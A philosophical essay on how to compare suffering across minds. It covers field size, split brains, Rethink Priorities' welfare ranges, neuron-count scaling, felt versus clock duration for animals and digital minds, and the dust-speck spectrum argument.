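Other thought experiments favour Fischer. In *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body and rewires both halves to make two functioning people. Tomasik suspects that most of us would show the two people more concern than the original one, though perhaps not twice as much. If experience size is what matters, each of them might count for only half as much as the original person. But people may be thinking of rights, such as the right to vote, and each of the two could have a full vote even if together they wouldn't suffer twice as much from an ice bath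 as the original person would.

A real split-brain patient may contain only one subject of experience. Rethink Priorities' *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds* puts the probability of more than one at no more than 0.1. If a patient with one subject suffers as much as anyone else, Fischer's figure falls to at most 0.1 × 1.98 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 1.1. The ice bath example is therefore mainly useful for testing principles.

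### What welfare ranges leave out

The dispute affects how much weight animals get. Rethink Priorities defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at one time. The researchers assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for welfare. They then searched the literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might indicate how intense such experiences can be. The results include a discount for the chance that a species feels nothing, and a partial adjustment for how fast experience runs. Some of them are as follows, with humans at 1:

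| Species | Median welfare range | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

Rethink Priorities describes these numbers as placeholders and says it finds it implausible that bees outrank salmon. The numbers are meant to estimate peak intensity, so the additive formula would multiply each one by the relative size of the animal's field. If a chicken's field were a tenth the size of a person's, its median would fall from 0.332 to about 0.033, and it would take about thirty chickens instead of three to match one person's capacity for suffering at a given moment.

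Nobody knows the true ratio. Rethink Priorities generally doesn't assume a difference between species without evidence, which is a sensible safeguard against bias in favour of humans. But leaving out breadth has the same effect as assuming that all fields are the same size, and there is no evidence for that either. Fruit flies, for example, show what look like symptoms of depression, which is some reason to think that they can have the same kinds of feelings as people, but not evidence about how broad their experience is.

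### Whether a signal is only as strong as its rivals

Tomasik suggests that the amount of suffering depends on how strong a signal is relative to the mind that receives it. Stubbing a toe may activate more nerve tissue in a person than a fatal electric shock does in a fruit fly. But the pain of a stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the fly's pain is "the most overwhelming thing in the world" to the fly.

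Tomasik illustrates the point with Harry, a human, and Sam, a snail. Harry is exercising to music when 500 neurons start to signal pain in his knee. His brain is also producing 500 signals of enjoyment, so he is unsure whether to stop. When the pain signals drop to 50, he carries on and hardly notices them. Sam is moving towards something attractive, with 5 signals of enjoyment, when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals. He recoils at once. Sam's shock and Harry's later knee pain both produce 50 pain signals, but the shock matters far more to Sam than the knee pain does to Harry.

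The researcher Carl Shulman replied that if all of Harry's feelings became ten times weaker, he could still make nearly all the same choices, but he would remember his earlier feelings as stronger and more important. This suggests absolute strength matters too. Tomasik answered that Sam would remember the same thing if his feelings became ten times weaker, so the comparison is still relative to each animal's starting point.

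The example shows that the shock outweighed everything else Sam was feeling, but it can't show that the shock was worse than Harry's knee pain, because neither animal chooses between the two. Trammell accepts that a small mind can be completely overwhelmed, but he thinks this is less bad than a larger mind being completely overwhelmed.

Tomasik points out that the relative view becomes absurd when taken to its limit. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer processor that guesses which instructions will come next. Its only goal, in a loose sense, is to guess correctly, so a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. If only relative strength mattered, a wrong guess would be as bad as the worst agony of a zebra being torn apart by predators. Giving equal weight to all minds above a minimum level of complexity, and none to those below, would let a tiny difference at the boundary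 decide whether a creature counts fully or not at all. Tomasik finds it more attractive to let weight increase gradually with complexity. He remains undecided overall, but he thinks that neither equal weights nor weights strictly proportional to brain size can be right.

### More sufferers inside one brain

A large brain might also contain more suffering because it contains more sufferers. According to the conscious-subsystems hypothesis, parts of a brain have their own experiences, which the person who talks and acts cannot access. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, argues that this is a serious possibility for typical adults. In the additive formula, such subjects would increase the number of sufferers, $N$, without making anyone's experience broader.

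Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument with two premises: some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone, and any such group remains conscious inside a larger conscious system. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a human brain contains about 400. Even someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.2 should then expect 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17 conscious subjects in a human brain.

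Fischer and colleagues think that these probabilities should be very low. Scientific theories of consciousness mostly identify brain activity that accompanies people's reports of being conscious, so similar activity in a few thousand neurons that cannot report anything is weak evidence that those neurons are conscious. Pleasure and pain also seem to depend on high-level functions such as selective attention, which a brain is unlikely to perform thousands of times at once. The extra neurons in a large brain more plausibly provide sharper senses and finer distinctions.

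They also mention a view closer to Trammell's, on which an experience is made up of something like pixels, and more pixels mean more consciousness. They expect only a few pixels to feel good or bad, so having many more pixels would add little suffering. Trammell replies that doubts about many separate subjects do not apply to the size of one subject's field. A single visual system produces a person's whole visual field, yet one person's field can be larger than another's. This answers the argument about separate subjects well, but it assumes that unpleasantness spreads over a field as colours do.

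### Degrees of consciousness

Creatures may also differ in how conscious they are. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply it does. Some researchers have objected that it makes no sense to call one creature more conscious than another. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that the comparison is meaningful.

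Consciousness might come in degrees in the sense that a whole experience can fade, as it does when someone falls asleep. An animal whose most alert state resembled human drowsiness might suffer less than a person even if its field were just as large. The additive formula has no factor for this, but one could multiply the intensity in each part of the field by a degree of consciousness between 0 and 1. A pain of intensity 6 at degree 0.5 would then count as 3. But drowsiness may already make pain feel less intense, in which case the extra factor would count the same difference twice. The Global Priorities Institute lists as an open question whether pains of equal intensity could differ in degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are.

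Lee also discusses atomism, the view that an experience consists of many indivisible smaller experiences. On this view, it is natural to call a creature more conscious if its experience contains more atoms. This is close to Trammell's idea of size, so a formula that included both the number of atoms and breadth could again count one difference twice. Trammell does not need atoms, however, because a continuous field can also have a size. The sizes of its parts can be added up even if the parts could not be conscious alone, just as the area of a lake is the sum of the areas of its parts whether or not those parts could exist separately.

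### How capacity for suffering grows with neuron count

Field sizes are unknown, but neuron counts are available for many species. If capacity for suffering is proportional to some power of the number of neurons $n$, then

$$
W \propto n^{k}.
$$

When the exponent $k$ is 1, a brain with twice as many neurons has twice the capacity. Capacity grows more slowly than neuron count if $k$ is below 1, and faster if it is above 1. Dividing a brain into $m$ equal parts that all remain conscious multiplies the total capacity by $m^{1-k}$. For two halves, Fischer's 1.98 corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.01, and Trammell's 0.99 to a $k$ of about 1.01.

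Rethink Priorities did not calculate its welfare ranges from neuron counts, but the ranges also suggest that welfare range grows slowly with neuron count. If welfare range is proportional to neuron count raised to a power, and humans have 86 billion neurons, the median for chickens implies an exponent of about 0.18. The median for bees, which have around 950,000 neurons, implies an exponent of about 0.23.

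There are several reasons to expect suffering to grow slowly with neuron count. Rethink Priorities found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the abilities that matter for welfare. Tomasik notes that human brains devote many neurons to tasks unrelated to pain, while bees have evolved to manage with very small brains. Worker honeybees have 59 distinct behaviours by one count, compared with 22 for moose. Large animals also need larger neurons, and they duplicate circuits to make their senses more precise.

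These arguments are stronger against a link between neuron count and intensity than against one between neuron count and breadth. Trammell can agree that extra neurons don't make any single pain more intense, but he still needs evidence that they enlarge the field of experience. Neither the number of behaviours nor the precision of the senses provides that evidence.

Trammell's argument that capacity grows faster than neuron count extends his objection about the split brain. He imagines taking a human brain apart and using the neurons to build the brains of several smaller animals, then of many still smaller ones. If capacity grows more slowly than neuron count, the first steps increase total capacity, but the last step leaves a heap of unconnected neurons with none. Trammell finds this rise and fall strange and thinks it more natural that breaking up a brain should reduce total capacity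 from the start. The pattern isn't obviously strange, though, since cutting up a large sheet of paper also produces more and more usable notes until the pieces become too small to write on.

Conscious experience might grow faster than the number of neurons because of the connections between them. *On Moral Scaling Laws* considers the possibility that every circuit containing one component of each type contributes to conscious experience. Doubling the components of two types would then produce four times as many circuits. But each circuit might matter less as their number rises, which could even bring the exponent below 1. *Super-additivity of consciousness* argues for faster growth in general but concedes that capacity for pain may level off among large vertebrates, because pain is a fairly simple function.

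The exponent may also depend on whether the comparison covers a single injury or a whole life. Tomasik imagines a human brain as a million insect-size parts, a tenth of which are in a bad state at any time. A punch in the face raises the number from 100,000 to 200,000, so it adds only 100,000 suffering parts, although the brain is a million times the size of an insect's. Over ten ordinary minutes, the brain contains a million part-minutes of suffering, while an insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute. In this picture, suffering from a single injury grows more slowly than brain size, while suffering over a whole life grows in proportion to it. The numbers are invented, and the picture depends on something like conscious subsystems. But if it is roughly right, the lifetime comparison is the relevant one for s-risks that would bring new beings into existence.

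The exponent makes an enormous difference for both insects and artificial minds. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any moment, which is about 2.5 million for each of roughly 8 billion people. Suppose that ants are conscious and have about as many neurons as a fruit fly, 200,000. Suppose also that the same rule applies to artificial minds, with their size measured in something equivalent to neurons:

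| Exponent | Ants needed to match one human | Capacity of all ants (all humans = 1) | Capacity of a mind 1,000 times human size (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 190,000 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 660 | 3,800 | 32 |
| 1 | 430,000 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 5.8 million | 0.4 | 4,000 |

Ants outweigh humanity in total capacity unless the exponent exceeds about 1.14. Many people care much less about insects than about birds or people, so they would welcome a high exponent. They may find the last column harder to accept, because the same exponent gives very large artificial minds far more weight than humans. Trammell points out this implication and doubts that people will find it intuitive. He also concedes that indifference to insects may just be bias in favour of minds like our own.

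Experts disagree about such large minds. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked specialists to estimate what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. Some were sceptical because capacity may grow more slowly than computing power. If capacity scales with computing power raised to the power of 0.5, such a mind would need a million times a human's computing power, and with an exponent of 0.2 it would need 10¹⁵ times as much. Others questioned whether it makes sense to say that one mind has 1,000 times another's capacity for welfare.

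Counting artificial minds is therefore not enough to measure how much they could suffer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) focuses on the number of individuals but notes that welfare may not rise in proportion to it. Suppose a civilisation has enough hardware for a million human-size minds. Using all of it for a single mind instead would reduce the total capacity for suffering a thousandfold if the exponent were 0.5, and increase it about sixteenfold if the exponent were 1.2.

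### Pains with a place and moods without one

All this assumes that suffering occupies parts of the field. Many researchers distinguish the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness and from the way it draws attention. Pain seems to be in a tooth or an arm, but perhaps only the sensation has a location, and the unpleasantness does not. Two aching arms could then be worse than one because both contribute to a single feeling of unpleasantness. Breadth would be one of the causes of intensity, and the formula would need only one intensity for each moment. In the split-brain case, the size of the field would no longer be a reason to halve each person's suffering.

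There is some evidence that the unpleasantness of pain has no location in the body. Fischer and colleagues note that physical pain appears to depend on brain regions similar to those involved in empathy for someone else's pain and in the pain of rejection, neither of which has to be felt in any part of the body. Trammell thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who denies that a burnt hand hurts in the hand. He adds that located unpleasantness would be useful because it would help the sufferer know which hand to pull out of the fire. But a located sensation that draws attention to the hand could do that too. Introspection probably cannot settle the matter, since a burnt hand would seem much the same either way.

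Attention might limit breadth even if unpleasantness does have a location. Trammell considers the idea that attention is like a spotlight that covers only part of the field. On this view, once pain fills the part covered by attention, further pain elsewhere adds little or nothing, so it would hardly matter whether someone in an ice bath kept one arm out. Trammell would still prefer to keep the arm out, which suggests to him that attention covers the whole field to some extent. If he is wrong, the formula should count the breadth of attention instead of the breadth of the field. The breadth of attention could also differ between species.

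Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, list a sharp pain in the shoulder and a certain melancholy among the experiences someone might have at the same time. The pain has an obvious location, but moods like melancholy are harder to place. Trammell suggests that depression may be worse than a sharp local pain because it takes up more of a person's attention. If a pain of intensity 8 fills a twentieth of the field and depression of intensity 2 fills all of it, the totals are 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the depression is five times as bad. Someone who thought the depression filled only a tenth of the field would get 0.2 for it and conclude that the pain was worse.

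Grief might also fill the field of experience, by making food tasteless and familiar rooms painful to look at, or it might have no extent. Trammell's argument allows for the second possibility, because he claims only that suffering with a location contributes to how bad an experience is, not that all suffering has a location. The additive formula would then need a separate term for grief, and someone would have to decide how to weigh it against pain such as an aching arm.

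## Clock time or felt time as the measure of duration

The additive formula sums suffering over time, and for human pain, clock time seems to be a good enough measure. But other minds may run at very different speeds. Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than nerve cells, so a computer might one day simulate a human brain at a million times its normal speed. If the simulated person were in pain for five minutes of clock time, they might live through about nine and a half years of pain.

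This person suffers a million times as much as someone who runs at normal speed and has an equally intense pain for the same five minutes, if we measure by felt duration (how long the experience feels), but the two suffer equally if we measure by clock time. Clock time is the time an ideal clock would show if it travelled with the sufferer. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about how long a pain lasts, but they all agree about what the sufferer's own clock shows.

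The choice also affects how much suffering a given amount of hardware can produce. Suppose a civilisation can simulate a million people in pain at normal speed, or use all its computers to run one of them a million times faster. By felt duration, either option produces a million years of suffering per calendar year. By clock time, the million slow minds still suffer for a million years in total, but the single fast mind suffers for only one year.

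### Judged duration and felt duration

Andreas Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, November 2025) gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, then and ever afterwards, that it was five. That person has still had six minutes of pain. Judged duration is only a belief about how much time has passed, which doesn't seem to make a pain better or worse, so if felt duration matters, it has to be a feature of the experience itself.

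Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration, but some evidence suggests that it can differ from felt duration. In studies that Mogensen cites, people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute. In a 2023 working paper, also called *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen adds that people with depression tend to feel time passing slowly, although their estimates of duration don't differ significantly from other people's. Reports of felt duration also have problems. Wearden and colleagues suspect that people who say time flew often mean only that they looked at a clock and were surprised.

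Time tends to seem slower when people are in pain and faster when they are enjoying themselves. If felt duration is the right measure, an hour of misery may contain more suffering than its clock time implies, and an hour of fun less happiness. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) presents this as support for pessimism. But Jason Schukraft, who studied the subject for Rethink Priorities, thinks most such everyday distortions are illusions. On a boring afternoon, people don't appear to move in slow motion, and a favourite song doesn't sound slower.

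Comparing different kinds of minds is even harder. A hummingbird, for example, presumably doesn't feel that time is passing slowly, because its own pace is the only one it knows. Mogensen first asks what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and then whether other minds are permanently different in that respect.

### Evidence from fast animals

A light that blinks fast enough looks steady. The rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency, and in people it is about 60 flashes per second. Some birds and insects can still see flicker at rates where people see a steady light. If felt duration rose in proportion to this frequency, an hour of clock time would compare with human experience as follows:

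| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency (flashes per second) | Felt length of one clock hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 15 minutes |
| Human | 60 | 1 hour |
| Pied flycatcher (a small bird) | 146 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 | 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |

Some animals also react very fast. Assassin flies need only 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, whereas human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain.

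But perceiving time in finer detail doesn't necessarily make it feel longer. Geoffrey Lee's *Subjective Duration* (2013) points out that human hearing has much finer temporal resolution than vision, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly for the ears than for the eyes. Closing one's eyes also cuts off a lot of information without making time speed up. The last column of the table therefore shows what would follow from a strong assumption, not a measurement of felt duration.

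Schukraft used 13 measures drawn from animals' nervous systems, reaction times and senses, not flicker alone, to estimate that songbirds and honeybees have between 2 and 10 times as many subjective moments per second as humans. He thought that the differences across all species span no more than a factor of a hundred, with humans near the middle, and he put the chance that some of these differences matter morally at about 70%. *The subjective experience of time*, his summary of the work, calls this research "quite speculative". Only a handful of studies had directly probed differences in felt time in humans, and none had tried to in other animals.

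Anyone who uses these estimates has to avoid counting speed twice, because Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges already include a partial adjustment for how fast experience runs. If a bee's welfare range has been raised fourfold because its experience runs four times as fast, an hour of its pain should count as one hour. Counting it as four felt hours would multiply the suffering by sixteen instead of four.

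### Why felt duration might be what matters

Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently from intensity. Two people can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and the pain matters morally, not the voltage. In a forum post, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen answers that this comparison only shows that we should time the sensation instead of its cause. If someone touches a hot stove for a second and the burn hurts for an hour, we should count the hour, but a clock can measure that. This seems correct, so Schukraft needs a further reason to prefer the pain's felt length to its length by the clock.

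Lee offers a more direct argument for felt time. In his example, you have to choose between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain. Just before one of them, someone will double the speed of all your brain's processing, so that the hour will feel like two hours of ordinary pain. It is common sense to choose the other session, even though both last an hour by the clock.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom rely on a similar intuition in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). As Mogensen reports, they argue that digital minds could have superhuman capacities for welfare and account for the vast majority of all future welfare. Speed is one of several reasons they give. Mogensen objects that, on the most plausible theories of what felt duration is, it doesn't matter in itself, though he doesn't deny that it may differ greatly between minds.

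### Racing thoughts

People in mortal danger often report that time slowed down. One student who lost control of the steering at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, although it took only a few seconds. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips attribute such reports to faster thinking, which makes external events seem slow by comparison. Most of the accident survivors interviewed in a 1977 study did report that their thoughts had sped up.

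The theory also fits an experiment in which people in free fall watched a display that alternated slightly too fast for them to follow. They later judged their own fall to have lasted much longer than someone else's, but their vision had not become any better at picking out rapid changes. This is what one would expect if only their thoughts had sped up.

Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse merely because more thoughts accompany it. Dread or closer attention can make something hurt more, but that is a change in intensity. If the intensity is fixed, he sees no reason why faster memories and plans should make someone's toothache worse.

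A defender of felt duration might reply that pain also sounds unimportant when a scientist describes it as the firing of nerve cells. Mogensen thinks the cases differ because everyone knows from experience what pain is like and why it matters, whereas felt duration is so elusive that we need a theory to understand what it is. Moreover, the theory about racing thoughts is itself a description of conscious experience, so nobody can dismiss it as a view from outside.

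*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, seems to be the fullest answer to Mogensen so far, though it addresses the 2023 version of his paper. It suggests that people who imagine faster thinking picture an ordinary racing mind. If the more basic perceptual processes sped up as well, the world would appear in slow motion instead, and it is much less obvious that a pain would then be just as bad as before. This is a good objection for digital minds, because running a simulated brain a million times faster speeds up everything in it, including whatever produces the pain. Mogensen's argument about thoughts that run alongside a pain doesn't cover that case.

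The theory is also hard to apply across species, because nobody has a unit for amounts of thought. Mogensen compares the task to judging whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Human minds may be similar enough for rough comparisons, but comparing a person with a honeybee could be meaningless.

### Pain in separate frames

In 1864 the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience consists of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that their rate sets our sense of time. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has recently defended a similar theory. On this view, each moment feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer when it takes up more moments.

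Some experiments on vision suggest that frames exist. A spinning wheel can appear to turn backwards in steady light, as wheels do in films, where the camera records separate images. In another experiment, people watched a stream of lines containing small shifts to one side or the other. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they were less than about 450 milliseconds apart. But when three shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. This is what would happen if the brain updated what it perceives at intervals and the third shift fell into the next interval. Not everyone finds such evidence convincing, and it concerns sight rather than pain.

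Mogensen objects to the seemingly obvious view that, if pain also comes in frames, more frames of it are worse. The objection is that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible, and it would have no separate frames to count unless each unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as one. In that case, eight hours of pain would absurdly be no worse for it than one second, if it was unconscious before and after. Someone could count frames in minds that have them and use clock time for the others, but would then need a way to compare the two kinds of mind.

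Mogensen also considers whether a higher frame rate might matter because it lets a mind feel every peak of a throbbing pain, where a slower mind feels only the average. This would be worse if badness rises faster than felt strength, as Mayerfeld thinks. But a perfectly steady pain has no peaks, so the frame rate would make no difference to it.

The other possibility is that consciousness flickers. Suppose that pain comes in bursts, or percepts, of $x$ milliseconds, with unconscious gaps of $y$ milliseconds between them. Pain then fills a fraction $x/(x+y)$ of the time. If the frame rate rises because the gaps shrink while each percept stays the same length, this fraction increases, but it can't exceed 1. The most that a faster frame rate can multiply the suffering by is therefore

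$$
\frac{1}{x/(x+y)} = \frac{x+y}{x} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}.
$$

With percepts of 30 milliseconds and gaps of 20, a minute contains 1,200 percepts and 36 seconds of pain. If the gaps vanish, it contains 2,000 percepts and 60 seconds of pain. The suffering rises by two thirds, as the formula predicts (1 + 20/30 ≈ 1.67). For suffering to rise a millionfold, the original gaps would have to be 999,999 times as long as the percepts. With gaps that long, a person awake for sixteen hours would be conscious for less than a tenth of a second in total.

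Even a small increase depends on guesswork. The experiments suggest that what we see changes in jumps, but consciousness might hold each image until the next one arrives, as a modern screen does, leaving no gaps. If there are gaps, each percept might also get shorter as the rate rises. With twice as many percepts, each half as long, the time in pain would stay the same. Most importantly, this explanation relies on clock time, since it attributes the faster mind's extra suffering to pain filling more of each minute.

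Michael St. Jules points out that the ceiling disappears if percepts take no time at all. It would then be natural to count twice as many percepts as twice as much pain, however short the gaps between them became. Measured by clock time, such a mind would have no suffering, because its moments of pain would add up to zero seconds. Mogensen called this an interesting objection, but the possibility is remote, at least for brains. Lee argues that experiences take some time because the brain processes that produce them do.

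### One life run at different speeds

Many people find felt duration most convincing when they think about simulations. In Mogensen's example, tiny probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from her birth to her death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times. One run takes an hour and another takes forty years. If a simulation can be conscious, each run creates a person who has exactly Simone's experiences. None of these people can tell how fast their run is going.

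All these lives seem to contain the same amount of suffering. By clock time, however, the forty-year run contains about 350,000 times as much as the one-hour run. Measuring by clock time also implies that an operator could double the suffering in a simulation by running it at half speed, even though the same events would occur in it.

The thesis presents a similar case from the subject's point of view. You wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game lasting a few minutes. If clock time is the right measure, all your joys and sorrows amounted to a few minutes' worth. The author finds this impossible to accept, and could not trade one second of agony for half a second of the same agony that felt like a million years. The author concedes, however, that it is hard to find a principle behind these reactions.

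One candidate principle is that experiences nobody can tell apart from the inside are equally bad. Mogensen points out that someone at the end of a single minute of pain, with false memories of five earlier minutes, can't tell that they haven't been in pain for six, but they have suffered less. The two experiences therefore have to be compared moment by moment, which requires a rule for pairing the moments. If moments are paired by clock time, the fast and slow Simones are easy to tell apart, since one may be a grandmother while the other is still an infant. If they are paired by felt time, the two are indistinguishable. Each rule assumes the answer it is supposed to support, that clock time is the right measure in the first case and felt time in the second.

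Mogensen tests whether two pains must be equally bad if their moments can be paired so that each feels just like its partner. Imagine a mind with almost no memory that feels a completely steady pain for one second and then ceases to exist. A second mind is exactly the same but lasts two seconds. Pair each moment $t$ of the shorter pain with the moment $2t$ of the longer one, so that 0.3 seconds goes with 0.6 and 0.5 goes with 1. Every moment of each pain then has a partner that feels just like it, and neither mind could tell which pain it was having. But the longer pain is surely worse, because it is the same at every moment and lasts twice as long.

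This defeats the principle, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure. If both minds run at the same speed, the two-second mind also has twice as much felt time, as long as felt duration is the sum of the felt durations of the parts, which Mogensen's working paper explicitly allows. If the two-second mind is instead the one-second mind run at half speed, its pain is no longer obviously worse, and the question is the same as whether the slow Simone suffers more than the fast one.

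The other argument for treating the runs alike is that they carry out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, specifies a sequence of steps but not how long each step takes. If minds are computations of this kind, it seems speed can't matter to them. Mogensen replies that this omission is a well-known weakness of the model. Real mental processes unfold in time, and even defenders of computational theories of mind add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation.

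He is right that a model that leaves out time can't prove that time is irrelevant, but he hasn't shown that taking longer over the same steps makes a pain worse. A commenter on his forum post points out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it, and suggests that this wait may matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. Suppose a moment of pain takes a billion steps of one nanosecond each. With a wait of one nanosecond after every step, it lasts two seconds, and with a wait of 999 nanoseconds, it lasts 1,000 seconds. If experience stops during the waits, both runs contain one second of pain, and even measuring by clock time gives them the same total. If the pain continues through the waits, the slower run is 500 times as bad by clock time. The simulated person would behave identically either way, so it is hard to see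 how anyone could find out which is true.

### Whether felt duration can be measured at all

Mogensen accepts that felt duration may exist but doubts that it matters. Lee's doubt is more basic, because he thinks experience has no internal time scale along which to add up pain. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A two-second event seems to Quickly the way a one-second event seems to Slowly, so time passes faster for Quickly. If both have an equally intense pain for five minutes, we might expect Slowly to feel more pain in total.

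On Lee's theory, a stream of consciousness is a series of brief experiences, each of which presents a short stretch of time all at once. For example, someone who hears two notes in succession has a single experience of one note following the other. Events can appear longer or shorter within one of these experiences, but no common scale applies to the whole series. At each moment of the five minutes, Quickly and Slowly feel pain of the same intensity. The pains themselves may therefore be exactly alike, although Slowly has more thoughts during the pain and will later feel that it lasted longer.

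There is some experimental evidence against a single scale of felt time for all the senses. If there were one, stretching felt time for a sound should also stretch it for a light seen at the same moment. When people hear an unexpected sound in a series of identical ones, it seems to last longer than the rest, but it doesn't make a flickering light appear to flicker more slowly. Each sense might still have its own scale.

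Impressions formed afterwards are a poor substitute for such a scale. They can change from one minute to the next, and someone disoriented by pain may have no impression of its length. Lee accepts that his theory leaves no straightforward way to measure amounts of pain. He also accepts that this is a problem for nearly every theory of what matters, since nearly all give some weight to the amount of pain.

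Lee's doubt seems more damaging to felt duration than to clock time. Even if five minutes of steady pain feel no different from fifteen at any moment, as he argues, the fifteen minutes can still be worse because more pain occurs. Measuring by the clock doesn't require the sufferer to feel how long the pain lasts. Mogensen suggests adding up the felt durations of the parts, which might make felt duration workable, but this requires a unit that is the same for every part and every mind, and the theories about thoughts and frames have not supplied one.

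### If neither kind of time matters in itself

In his working paper, Mogensen gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt duration matters fundamentally. On this view, a longer pain is usually worse because of some deeper property that tends to increase with time. He doesn't say what this property might be, and the published paper leaves the suggestion out.

One possible measure is the number of times a brain or computer completes the process that produces the pain. All of Simone's lives would then contain the same suffering, because each run goes through the same processes. Two seconds of steady pain would be twice as bad as one if the process ran at the same speed, and racing thoughts would make no difference unless they changed the pain. This measure fits the intuitions about all three cases, but it leaves open what counts as completing the process once and whether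 one completion in a bee matters as much as one in a person. It would also make a fast digital mind's pain a million times as bad per minute as a human's, so rejecting felt duration may not be enough to reject Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion.

Schukraft puts the chance that the speed of experience differs across species in morally relevant ways at 70%. Mogensen finds 10% to 30% more plausible, though he describes his view as unstable. He would give less weight than Schukraft to fast animals such as the pied flycatcher, more to slow ones such as the leatherback turtle, and much less to fast digital minds.

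How much worse a minute of pain is in a fast mind than in a human depends on how one handles uncertainty about the right measure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that felt duration is the right measure and a 90% chance that clock time is. If a minute of human pain counts as 1 on both measures, a clock minute of equally intense pain in a mind that runs a million times faster has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 100,001. On these figures, even someone who strongly doubts that felt duration is the right measure should be mainly concerned with fast minds. But one could equally count the fast mind's minute as 1 on both measures. The human minute then has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.000001 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.9, so the fast mind's minute is only about 1.1 times as bad. The results differ only because of which minute serves as the unit, and the dispute about time does not settle that choice.

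## Whether enough mild suffering can outweigh extreme suffering

In the additive formula, a large enough value of one factor can always make up for a small value of another. Very mild suffering can therefore total more than extreme suffering if it lasts long enough or enough beings experience it. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed what has become the standard test of this idea when he asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an enormous number of people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in one eye, with no further effects. He set the number of people at 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

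Under the formula, far fewer specks than that would outweigh the torture. Suppose the torture is a million times as intense as the irritation from a speck, both fill the same breadth, and the irritation lasts one second. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so the torture involves as much suffering as about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ specks. That is about 200,000 specks for every person alive today, but far fewer than the 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example. If each of those beings got one speck, their total suffering would be over six billion times that of the torture.

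Yudkowsky accepts that the specks are worse. Many people find this absurd and take it as a reason to reject utilitarianism. But the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (March 2026) that some philosophers with no utilitarian sympathies, including Michael Huemer and Dustin Crummett, agree with Yudkowsky.

### The spectrum argument

The best-known argument for Yudkowsky's answer gets from torture to specks in small steps. With one assumption spelled out, the version in Bentham's Bulldog runs as follows:

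1. A finite series of pains leads from torture to a dust speck, and each pain is only slightly less intense than the one before.
2. However many people have one of these pains, it would be worse if 100,000 times as many had the next one instead.
3. If X is worse than Y, and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
4. Therefore, some number of dust specks is worse than one person's torture.

The second premise is known as Replacement and the third as transitivity. For example, the series could start with one person in scalding water at 200 degrees. A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. If the scale is Fahrenheit and water at 110 degrees is merely uncomfortable, the series takes 9,000 steps and ends with 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people. The argument shows only that this many people would be enough to outweigh the first person's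 suffering. The additive formula would require far fewer, because having a hundred times as many people at each step far more than makes up for the water being a hundredth of a degree cooler.

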